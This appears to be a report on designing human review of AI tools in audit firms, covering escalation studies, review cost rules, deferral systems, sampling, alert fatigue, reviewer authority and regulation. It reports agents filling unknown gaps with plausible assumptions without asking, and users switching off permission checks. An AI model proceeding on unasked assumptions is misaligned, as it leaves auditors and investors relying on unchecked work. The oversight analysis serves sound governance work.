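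In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested escalation by giving eight LLMs real cases in which people had already decided, for example, whether to approve a loan or whether to keep a hotel booking. Each model predicted the person's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. In most tests, they also gave the model the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases.

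Given the same information, the models behaved very differently. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once accuracy passed about 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, did so only above 91%. Size didn't explain the differences, because in other families the larger model was more cautious. A firm's reviewers may therefore receive far more or far fewer cases after it switches models, even if the new model is equally accurate.

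DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy figures and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 too high on some cases about toxic comments. Similarly, if a model escalated the right lease summaries, that would be weak evidence that it would escalate the right revenue contracts.

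GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%, when the prompt stated that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for an escalation and the model had more room to reason. A small Qwen model hardly improved when told the penalties alone, but went from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes. Training that model to write out the penalty calculation brought it to 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on.

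That 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the trained model could read the accuracy figure in its prompt and do the calculation. Without the figure, it made up an accuracy estimate and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught it how to use a known chance of error, but nobody can give an audit tool that number.

Sometimes the tool should ask a person because it lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, most with three to five gaps that an agent could fill only by asking. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An audit agent would face the same problem if told to list "unusual" journal entries.

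Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the missing facts, and 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. It found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions addressed a gap. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14% of the gaps, and its success rate dropped from 86.0% to 5.3%. Because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that a guess would almost always fail, the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work, where the obvious assumption is often right. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. But they often filled a gap with a plausible assumption and carried on, which would worry any auditor.

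Many gaps also become visible only once the work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions before it could look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps. A single control point at the planning stage would therefore come too early to catch most of them.

Escalation is still useful. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Without those pauses, people would step in even less.

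### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule says when to review a particular output. Review it when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent.

Suppose an uncorrected error costs £5,000 and a review costs £40. If the reviewer corrects 70% of errors, review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 40 ÷ (0.7 × 5,000), or about 1.1%. If the reviewer corrects only 30%, that threshold rises to about 2.7%. Fewer reviews are worthwhile when the reviewer is weak, which is an argument for improving review before cutting it. Firms can measure d, the share of errors a reviewer corrects, by methods such as seeding known errors.

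DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same kind of rule but assume that the human is always right, so d is 1. With these figures, their rule would escalate any case with an error chance above 0.8%. Researchers often make this assumption. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), which describes a system that passes difficult questions to a human expert, acknowledges that it treats the expert as "an omniscient oracle". If the reviewer corrects only 30% of errors, a rule built on that assumption also escalates cases with an error chance between 0.8% and 2.7%, where a review costs more than it is expected to save.

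Reviewers also override output that was right. If f is the chance of that happening and k is what it costs, the rule becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × k

The trusting reviewer in the earlier example overrode 5% of correct conclusions. The table shows how likely an error must be for a review to be worthwhile if f is 5% and the other figures stay the same.

| Share of errors corrected (d) | No needless overrides | Needless override costs £200 | Needless override costs £5,000 |
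|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 16.6% |

Wrongly overriding a tool's all-clear might cost £200 for an hour or two of unnecessary work, which barely affects whether human review is worthwhile. If a reviewer instead dismisses a real problem that the tool found in the client's accounts, the cost might be £5,000, which matters much more. The case for having people second-guess a tool is therefore weaker when it has reported a problem than when it has given the all-clear, unless the reviewers are good at recognising true findings.

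The rule is most useful when some outputs are much riskier than others. Ignoring needless overrides again, suppose a tool produces 900 routine summaries, 0.5% of them wrong, and 100 difficult ones, 10% of them wrong. With a reviewer who corrects 70% of errors, checking the difficult ones costs £4,000 and prevents an expected £35,000 of losses. Checking the routine ones costs £36,000 but prevents only £15,750. A trigger that sends only the difficult summaries to the reviewer therefore keeps most of the benefit of checking everything, for a tenth of the cost. If all 1,000 summaries had the same 5% chance of error, the rule would require reviewing every one.

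Two of the inputs, L and p, are hard to estimate in an audit. The audit team pays c out of its own budget, while investors bear much of L, so a team that sets L itself will probably set it too low. A central technical group is better placed to set it. The chance of error, p, is hard to estimate when it is tiny. A one-in-10,000 chance of a £50 million misstatement easily justifies a £40 review, but no test of a few hundred cases can distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million. A rule that sends every very large item to a human avoids the need to estimate p.

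### Software that decides when to defer

Two lines of computer science research try to automate these choices. In selective prediction, a model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to someone else. In learning to defer, the system also learns how well the available human does on different kinds of case. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of classifying a lease correctly. It should keep the case if the only available reviewer is a junior who gets 70% of such leases right, and pass it on if a specialist who gets 95% right is available.

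The hard part of deferring to a human is learning about that human. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that conventional systems are trained on a fixed group of experts and do poorly with new ones, and it proposes a method that adapts to a new expert from a few examples. Audit teams change from year to year, so an audit firm would need a similar method.

The same person's reliability also varies over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work assumes an expert's reliability is fixed, though people get tired. Their system uses each expert's recent results to predict how reliable that expert will be on the next case, and assigns the case based on those predictions. In principle, it could stop sending difficult contracts to an auditor who has started missing things late in the evening.

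To do that, the system needs quick feedback on whether the auditor was right. A radiologist's reading can be compared with a later biopsy, but an auditor's misjudgment of a contract may go undiscovered for years or forever. Seeded errors would give faster feedback, but only on errors someone thought to plant.

*Fail Fast, or Ask* raises a different objection, that learning to defer adapts the AI to the human, which seems impractical for a customer who rents a huge LLM and can't retrain it. Its system instead puts a fast model in front of a slower reasoning model and leaves the hardest questions to a human. It could beat the reasoning model's accuracy while cutting the waiting time by around 30%, though this result assumes that the human expert is all-knowing.

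An AI tool can also defer to a stronger AI before anyone involves a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior model that keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and hands the task over when the expected benefit is large enough. In simulations, the gains depended on calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that prove right. The paper leaves open whether the signals from current LLMs are calibrated well enough. Better routing software doesn't remove the problem of confident errors, because it also needs some sign that a case is risky.

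### Random checks of unflagged output

Random checks can find errors that no other trigger catches. An auditor picks some of the unflagged output at random and reviews it in full. In the FRC's example, this would mean reviewing some of the contracts that scored below the threshold. The choice has to be random, because an auditor who picks the contracts that look interesting will learn little about the rest.

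Suppose 5% of the unflagged items are wrong. Each randomly chosen item then has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that 59 of them are all right is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. An auditor who checks 59 random items and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 items without an error.

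If the auditor finds one error in 59 items, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 8%. A firm that wants to allow for one error and still conclude that the rate is below 5% should plan to check 93 items from the start.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only 70% could easily report a sample as clean when it contains errors. If that reviewer finds no errors in 59 items, the result shows only that the error rate is below about 7%. They would need to find none in 85 items to show that it is below 5%. Random checks should go to careful reviewers with plenty of time, because these checks measure the tool as well as correcting it.

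A clean sample gives very little evidence about rare, large errors. If a client has 1,000 unselected contracts and one of them contains a £20 million misstatement, a random check of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. In 94.1% of cases, the auditor misses the misstatement and gets a reassuring result. Even if the error rate is below 5%, dozens of the 1,000 contracts could be wrong, and the sample doesn't show how large those errors are.

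Auditors can sample in proportion to value, which makes a £1 million contract a hundred times as likely to be selected as a £10,000 one. This helps if the client has recorded the large contract at its full value, but it helps little if the client has recorded it at a fraction of its true value or left it out of the records.

Checking 59 extra items on every audit may be too much for a small client. A firm could instead combine random checks across many audits to monitor the tool's overall error rate. But a low overall rate can hide a high rate at one unusual client, so the firm would still need some checks on clients whose contracts differ from the ones it tested.

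### Alert fatigue

Each of these triggers seems sensible alone, and a cautious firm may adopt them all. This can cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request for review because there are so many.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. Most of those actions are presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

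Anthropic used these results to promote the automated check that replaces the requests, so it had an interest in reporting that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, while an auditor whose name goes in the file has more reason to care. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

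Field data support this. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. If a firm's triggers are annoying enough, its staff may find a way to switch them off, leaving the firm with fewer checks than a shorter list would have provided.

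Adding triggers can reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch, even if everyone follows them, because the extra work can make reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 30 errors. One trigger flags 100 outputs containing 20 of the errors, and reviewers catch 70% of those, or 14. The firm then adds a looser trigger, which flags another 400 outputs containing five more errors. If the extra work cuts the catch rate to 50%, reviewers catch only 12 or 13 of the 25 errors, despite reviewing five times as many outputs.

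People scrutinize some requests more than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be worse, or more a matter of taste, so this doesn't prove that people are better at finding errors in them. But a plan gives the user more to consider, and it comes once at the start of a job instead of repeatedly during it. For an audit agent, one approval of the proposed tests is probably more useful than dozens of approvals to open individual files.

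A firm can also let one approval cover several similar actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, reads files without needing approval. Its users approve file edits for a session at a time and can approve a type of command permanently for a project. If a later command of that type looks suspicious, the agent can still require fresh approval. Similarly, an audit agent could need one approval to read the client's contract folder and a new one to open anything else.

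## Who reviews and what they may decide

A trigger can send a doubtful lease summary to someone who doesn't know enough to judge it, or who can see that it is wrong but has no power to reject it. At least six people or groups in an audit firm have some say over a tool's output. The powers below are a proposal that draws on the FRC's guidance and on how audit teams already operate, since no auditing standard divides the work in exactly this way.

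| Role | What they need to know | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prompts the tool | The task, the uses the firm has approved, the tool's known faults | Discard the output, or do the work without the tool |
| First reviewer | The client, and the work itself | Reject the output, demand rework from the evidence, pause the tool on this task |
| Specialist | The technical subject, such as property valuation | Reject output in that subject, and hold up sign-off until someone settles a disagreement |
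| Engagement partner | The whole audit, and where the team relied on AI | Overrule any conclusion, order more work, stop the tool on this audit |
| Independent quality reviewer | Comparable audits | Challenge significant judgements and withhold approval of the report |
| Central technical team | How the tool works, what auditing standards require, how the tool performs across the firm | Certify, restrict or withdraw the tool everywhere |

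The power to reject AI output is separate from the power to order rework, which costs money. A junior auditor who is allowed to reject an AI summary of a lease, but has no budgeted hours for anyone to read the lease itself, will probably change a few words and approve the summary.

The FRC wants reviewers who can identify the deficiencies a tool might produce. Audit and accounting knowledge may be enough for some uses, while others call for a specialist. A sensible test is whether the reviewer could have produced the output without the tool, given enough time. Almost any auditor could summarise a year of board minutes, but few could value an office block, and the rest could not properly review an AI's valuation of one, however carefully they read it. Seniority is a poor substitute for this test, because a partner who last read a whole lease ten years ago may be worse at reviewing a lease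 summary than someone in their third year.

The quality reviewer is an experienced auditor from outside the team who evaluates the team's significant judgements. This review adds little protection against AI errors. Under a quality standard of the AICPA, the American accountancy body, the reviewer doesn't have to obtain evidence, and the review doesn't change the partner's duties. If an AI tool misreads a contract and the team files the result as routine, the reviewer will probably never see it.

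The central team can spot problems that are invisible on any one audit. Suppose 400 audit teams each use a tool for 25 summaries, and an update to the underlying model raises its error rate from 2% to 6%. The average team's errors would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which would not seem unusual, but the central team could see the firm's total rise from 200 to 600.

The FRC suggests that firms monitor tools for patterns of failure and consider recertifying a tool after a material update, a change of use or a run of poor performance. But the central team will miss much of the pattern if auditors quietly correct their own workpapers, so whoever corrects an AI error should have to report it. The team that built a tool may be slow to withdraw it, so a firm could give the final decision to whoever runs its quality management.

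### Can the person who prompted the tool review its output?

The FRC's definition of a human in the loop covers both people who direct a tool and people who review its output, and it does not stop one auditor from doing both. An auditor in both roles can still catch some errors. For example, if a tool's summary of a loan agreement mentions a waiver that the bank never granted, the auditor who asked for the summary can find the mistake by reading the agreement.

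Having auditors review the output of their own prompts works badly when the error began with the auditor. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor prompts a tool to compare each of a client's controls with set criteria, then combine the results into an overall evaluation. The prompt doesn't mention weaknesses that several controls share, so the evaluation may be too favourable. An auditor who didn't think of shared weaknesses when writing the prompt is unlikely to think of them when reading the answer.

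The FRC recommends review by other team members to guard against misuse of good output. Someone who has mistaken a summary of the lease clauses for a summary of the whole contract can reread it several times without noticing the mistake.

Suppose 100 errors reach the first review. The tool made 70 of them, and the prompter caused the other 30 by asking the wrong question or uploading the wrong file. If the prompter does the review and catches 60% of the tool's errors and 10% of their own, they find 45 in total. A colleague who catches half of each kind finds 50, despite being worse at spotting the tool's errors.

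ISQM 1, the international standard on firms' quality management, requires more experienced team members to review the work of less experienced ones. An LLM isn't a team member, so a junior who prompts one and checks its draft has prepared a workpaper, and someone else still has to review it. If a firm counted the junior's check as the required review, the same person could end up both preparing and reviewing the workpaper, which used to involve two people.

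The prompter should make the first check but should not be the only reviewer of anything the audit relies on. The second review can be lighter if a central team wrote the prompt, as in the FRC's board-minutes example, where an auditor who wants to change a prewritten prompt can consult that team first. It should be more thorough with agentic tools, because an auditor who set the goal and approved the plan has already made several decisions that the output depends on, and has some reason to like the result.

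### What binds auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team, so that members do their work as directed and the work supports their conclusions. According to a note in the planning standard, *AS 2101*, help from other team members with supervision and review doesn't "replace or reduce" the partner's responsibility. The PCAOB (2024) has also clarified that partners must exercise due professional care when they supervise and review.

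These rules are about supervising people. On a natural reading, the partner supervises the auditor who used the tool, and that auditor is responsible for the output. The partner can delegate checking 500 AI summaries but remains responsible if nobody does it.

A second set of rules, the PCAOB's new quality control standard QC 1000, covers the firm as a whole and takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB postponed the standard by a year (PCAOB, 2025) and amended it in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The US securities regulator, the SEC, approved the amendments on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Three of the amendments affect how a firm might organise oversight of AI, although none is about AI.

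The first lets firms divide certain quality-control roles among several people and give them to outsiders. A small practice with no AI engineers could use this to bring in expertise, but splitting a role also makes it easier for each person to assume that somebody else has the power to withdraw a tool.

Under the second, a firm with several defences against the same risk may now consider all of them when deciding whether its quality control is deficient. For example, a firm that barely tested its contract tool might argue that human review compensates. That is reasonable only if the firm has measured how many of the tool's errors its reviewers catch and found that they catch most of them.

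The third narrows a firm's duty to consider whether similar deficiencies exist elsewhere. After finding a deficiency on one audit, the firm has to do this only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This limit makes more sense for human mistakes than for AI ones, because a careless junior affects a handful of clients, whereas a tool that misses refund clauses may miss them on every audit where it's used. A minor AI error on one audit can therefore be a reason to check the others, even if the standard doesn't require it.

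Many countries outside the United States use or adapt the IAASB's international standards. ISA 220 gives the engagement partner overall responsibility for the quality of the audit and calls for the partner's involvement throughout. Its supporting material lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement. ISQM 1 requires firms to manage their technology as well as their people, and to have a way of resolving differences of opinion within a team. The FRC cites the UK version of ISQM 1 when it explains why firms certify their tools.

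None of these standards specifies how a person should review AI output. Svetlana Gadzhieva, in an opinion article for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, describes PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis that apply to calendar-year 2026 audits. The amendments require auditors to evaluate whether information from such tools is relevant and reliable. If auditors use the technology in detailed testing, they must also investigate the items it identifies, so a reviewer can't simply dismiss them. But the amendments don't cover AI specifically or how firms govern it. Gadzhieva adds that firms assume the older standards permit AI, and that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

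The PCAOB has a research project on data and technology, and its staff plan guidance on how companies and auditors use what the board calls "super intelligence". In October, the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI that offers advice but doesn't have the force of a standard. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports the AICPA's warning that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism.

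### Two models from outside auditing

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the overseer. It requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

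Most audit tools fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not auditing. But the list also includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour, so software that scores auditors on how many errors they catch and sends the difficult contracts to the best of them could be high-risk, even if the tool that reads the contracts isn't.

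The duties for these listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a firm with such software needs to check which date is in force.

How data protection law treats a decision depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Token approval by a human doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. According to guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also uses "meaningful human involvement" as its test.

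This seldom affects a financial audit, because the audit opinion is about a company's accounts. It is more likely to affect internal audit. If a tool flags an employee's expense claims as fraudulent and the employer dismisses the employee because of the flag, the decision has a serious effect on a person. Someone must therefore have examined the receipts and been free to disagree with the tool. That is a sensible standard for a covenant summary too, whether or not the law requires it.

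### Authority that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines mistaken assumptions that organisations make about human overseers. The paper does not interpret the law. Its examples come from public services, medicine and transport, but several would be familiar to auditors.

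It is a mistake to assume that overseers have the authority to decide. The EDPS cites England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An audit firm could easily make the same mistake by setting up an AI committee that discusses every tool but has no power to withdraw one.

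Polish job centres gave their staff more authority than that, at least formally. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

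Seniority could have the same effect in an audit, even without a prohibition. Suppose a second-year auditor doubts an AI conclusion on revenue, but the partner has told the client that the work is finished, and the firm has spent a year promoting the tool. The firm's policy allows the auditor to reject the conclusion, but they have to do it in front of the person who writes their appraisal.

Pressure to work quickly can also make a reviewer's authority useless. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Staff were responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. The EDPS concludes that staff had the power to override the system in theory, but management's priorities made that power ineffective. An audit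 manager who judges juniors by how many workpapers they clear sets a similar target.

Paperwork can discourage disagreement even when no manager intends this. If approval takes one click and an override needs a 20-minute memo, a reviewer with six doubtful drafts and an hour left can override at most three. A firm could ask for a short reason for both approvals and overrides. A reviewer approving a summary, for example, might note which clauses they read.

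The EDPS notes that overseers may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. A reviewer who needlessly overrides a tool wastes the team's time and is easily blamed for it. If the reviewer approves a wrong draft, the error may never be discovered, and if it is, the reviewer can point out that the firm had certified the tool. Even a correct override may earn little credit, since its main result is that a problem was avoided. A cautious employee could reasonably conclude that approval is safer for them, even though it is not safer for investors.

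The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS describes an experiment relevant to the last condition. The European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

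Giving auditors more power to override the AI could therefore backfire. An audit team usually finds it convenient to conclude that the accounts are fine and the work is finished. Reviewers with complete freedom might accept the AI's all-clears and dismiss its warnings, which is the worst combination for anyone relying on the audit.

A better rule would depend on whether the tool's output is an all-clear or a warning. Any reviewer, however junior, should be able to reject an all-clear, and the rejection should stand until someone has examined the evidence. To dismiss a warning, the reviewer should need the agreement of a second person, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the deadline. If the reviewer and the partner still disagree, the question should go to a technical partner outside the team. This rule would slow down some audits. It would be unbearable with a tool that produces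 hundreds of false warnings, so the firm would have to fix such a tool first.

### Liability when AI did the work

Courts may add to the fear of blame. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, presented at an accounting conference in 2022, describes an experiment in which jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks. It seemed to arise because jurors trusted the AI-based approach less.

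The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be slight or decisive. Attitudes may also have changed since 2022, because many more people now use AI. The bigger limitation for designing human review is that the reported comparison is between audit work done by AI and audit work done by humans. It does not show how jurors would treat a firm whose auditor checked the AI's work, which is the arrangement most firms say they have.

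A firm might respond to this risk by adding a reviewer's name to every AI output. If the reviewer has two minutes per document, this may protect the firm but nobody else, and that protection may fail if a lawyer asks what the reviewer did in that time. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

It would be fairer to match responsibility to power. The reviewer should answer for errors that a competent person could have found with the evidence and time available. The central team should answer if the tool's developers knew that it missed refund clauses and didn't tell anyone. The partner should answer for letting the deadline cut the review short. These distinctions govern how a firm treats its own staff and wouldn't reduce the partner's responsibility to the regulator.

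Fear of regulators can also distort audit work. Gadzhieva reports a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might demand so much documentation of AI models that AI-assisted procedures become harder to defend than manual sampling. Firms would then have a reason to avoid a tool even if it found more misstatements.

### Reviewing work that nobody taught them to do

All of these powers depend on the reviewer's ability to recognise a wrong answer. Auditors have traditionally learned to do that by preparing workpapers early in their careers, but AI tools are now taking over many of those tasks.

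In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. She called this "an impossible task". That is closer to the truth when the output is a judgement, such as whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans, because the reviewer has no document to compare it with. It is too strong for much of audit, since a person can compare a summary with a contract even if the tool reads faster.

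The FRC identifies the erosion of knowledge and expertise as a risk to firms but leaves it outside the scope of its guidance, which covers only audit quality on engagements that use the tools. Over time, that risk is hard to separate from audit quality, because today's trainees will review such engagements in a few years.

Holmstrom and Peters use self-determination theory to explain how the damage might happen. The theory holds that people's motivation depends on control over what they do, a sense of competence, and connection with others. Generative AI could weaken all three for a junior auditor, who makes fewer of the judgements, gets less practice, and takes questions to a chatbot instead of a colleague. They expect less motivated auditors to consider less evidence and process it less deeply, even on work done without AI.

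Their second planned experiment also includes a possible remedy. Before the later audit task, some participants will rank reasons for finding work rewarding in itself, while the rest rank something unrelated to auditing. If lost motivation is the problem, the exercise should help auditors who used AI on the first task more than those who did it by hand. If it helped both groups equally, that would suggest the exercise is good for auditors in general, and would provide little evidence about the effect of AI.

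Even a clear result would apply only to motivation from one task to the next. It couldn't show how three years of approving loan-loss calculations affects someone who has never done one.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, cites research in which university students used LLMs for writing and research tasks. They made less mental effort than students who used ordinary search, and their reasoning and arguments were poorer. The board member worries that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking in the same way, and suggests that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than "human-in-the-loop". The student research is only suggestive about auditors, because poorer work on an assisted task is different from a lasting loss of skill.

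Juniors can also learn from reviewing. One who used to prepare 60 lease summaries in two years might now check 300, and so see more unusual clauses. Whether they learn from those clauses probably depends on whether they open the leases and whether anyone tells them what they missed.

If juniors are learning little, a firm may not notice for years, because its current managers learned by preparing workpapers themselves and may still review AI output well. If it takes five years to become a manager, a firm that automated its lease work in 2026 would begin promoting managers who had never done that work in about 2031. Good review results in 2027 would be weak evidence of how well those managers will review.

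Firms could require people to prepare some work by hand before they become reviewers. For example, a junior might summarise twenty leases without AI, then show that they can find the mistakes in summaries of another ten, before approving the tool's summaries. Twenty is a guess, and the right number surely differs between leases and loan losses. Pilot projects could provide this practice with little extra work. The FRC notes that when a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often carry out the alternative procedures in full alongside it. If juniors did that work before seeing the AI's answer, the firm would train reviewers while testing the tool.

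## Source citations and other evidence shown to the reviewer

Even a well-trained reviewer with the power to reject a draft needs something to check it against. Many AI tools now supply source citations for this purpose, which saves the reviewer a lot of searching. But a summary can have a correct citation after every sentence and still leave out information the auditor needs.

### How the board-minutes tool works

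Board minutes record what a company's directors discussed and decided. Auditors read them for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or a dispute with the bank. The tool in the FRC's first worked example summarises a year of minutes in four steps, and each step gives the reviewer something different to check.

| Step | What the tool does | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed identifier | Whether a cited passage exists, and which passages the summary never cites |
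| Meeting summaries | Summarises each meeting separately | One short summary against one set of minutes |
| Themes | Searches the whole year's minutes for patterns | Whether the cited passages really concern the same issue |
| Synthesis | Combines the meeting summaries and themes | Whether anything vanished or changed meaning on the way |

The identifiers make checking much faster. If a summary mentions a supplier's late deliveries and cites passage 7.12 rather than "the July minutes", the reviewer has one paragraph to read instead of perhaps thirty pages to search.

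The prompts tell the LLM to follow the headings in the minutes, so a missing heading may reveal a skipped agenda item. They also tell it to include a matter if it isn't sure of its relevance. This makes the summary longer, but an auditor can skip an irrelevant paragraph more easily than notice a missing one.

The tool searches for themes because some risks show up only across several meetings. A board might mention the same supplier's late deliveries in March, July and October without calling them a problem. A reviewer can check those three passages in a few minutes. Finding a theme the tool missed is much harder and usually means reading the whole year's minutes.

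To check the synthesis, the reviewer needs to see the meeting summaries as well as the final version. The FRC's example doesn't require this, but a firm should probably do it, because similar tools seem to go wrong when they combine material. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three "deep research" tools, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a cited report. They compared a sample of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received.

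Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one tool and 14.9% in another. In a third tool, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts. The tools ran on different models, so the division of work may explain only part of the gap, but the results still support the FRC's choice to summarise each meeting first. In the third tool, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it, so a reviewer short of time might start by comparing the synthesis with the meeting summaries.

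The firm in the FRC's example still has an auditor read the minutes, so the tool doesn't save all the reading time. It mainly helps the auditor decide which passages to read slowly, and it may point out a theme they would have missed.

### Four questions about a citation

A reviewer can ask four things about a cited statement:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the statement?
- Is it the right source for this point?
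- What did the draft leave out?

Software can usually check whether a cited passage exists, but a person has to read it to find out whether it supports the statement. Choosing the right source also takes knowledge of the client. Suppose a summary cites clause 8 of a loan agreement, which limits debt to 3.0 times earnings, but the client and the bank signed an amendment in May that lowered the limit to 2.5. The clause exists and matches the summary word for word, so a reviewer who only follows the link will miss the error. A reviewer who knows the client may remember the amendment.

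Omissions are different because there is no citation to follow. Suppose the July minutes contain four passages:

| Passage | Content | Cited in the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The board approved £4 million for a new warehouse | Yes |
| 7.2 | The finance director reported that the company met its loan covenants at 30 June | Yes |
| 7.3 | A former distributor is suing for £6 million, and the company's solicitors expect the distributor to win | No |
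| 7.4 | The next meeting is on 14 September | No |

The AI summary reads: "The board approved £4 million for a new warehouse (7.1) and heard that the company met its covenants at 30 June (7.2)." Both statements are accurate and correctly cited, so a reviewer who follows every citation finds nothing wrong. But the reviewer never sees a lawsuit that the summary omits, for which the company probably needs to set money aside.

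A completeness check starts from the minutes instead of the summary. The tool lists every passage the summary doesn't cite, and the reviewer reads those. Here the list is 7.3 and 7.4, so the reviewer finds the lawsuit almost immediately.

Auditors already know this distinction from testing accounts. They look for sales that never happened by tracing ledger entries to delivery notes, and for unrecorded sales by tracing delivery notes to the ledger. Following citations is like the first test, in that it can reveal claims the source doesn't support but not information the AI left out.

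The list of uncited passages can also omit relevant information. If the finance director had mentioned the lawsuit while reporting on the covenants, it would be in passage 7.2, which counts as cited and so isn't on the list. Shorter passages make this less likely, and reading the minutes in full solves it. Neither method finds minutes that the client never handed over. The reviewer can check for those using passage 7.4, a routine note that the board planned to meet on 14 September. There should be minutes of that meeting or a reason why there are none.

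### How accurate AI citations are

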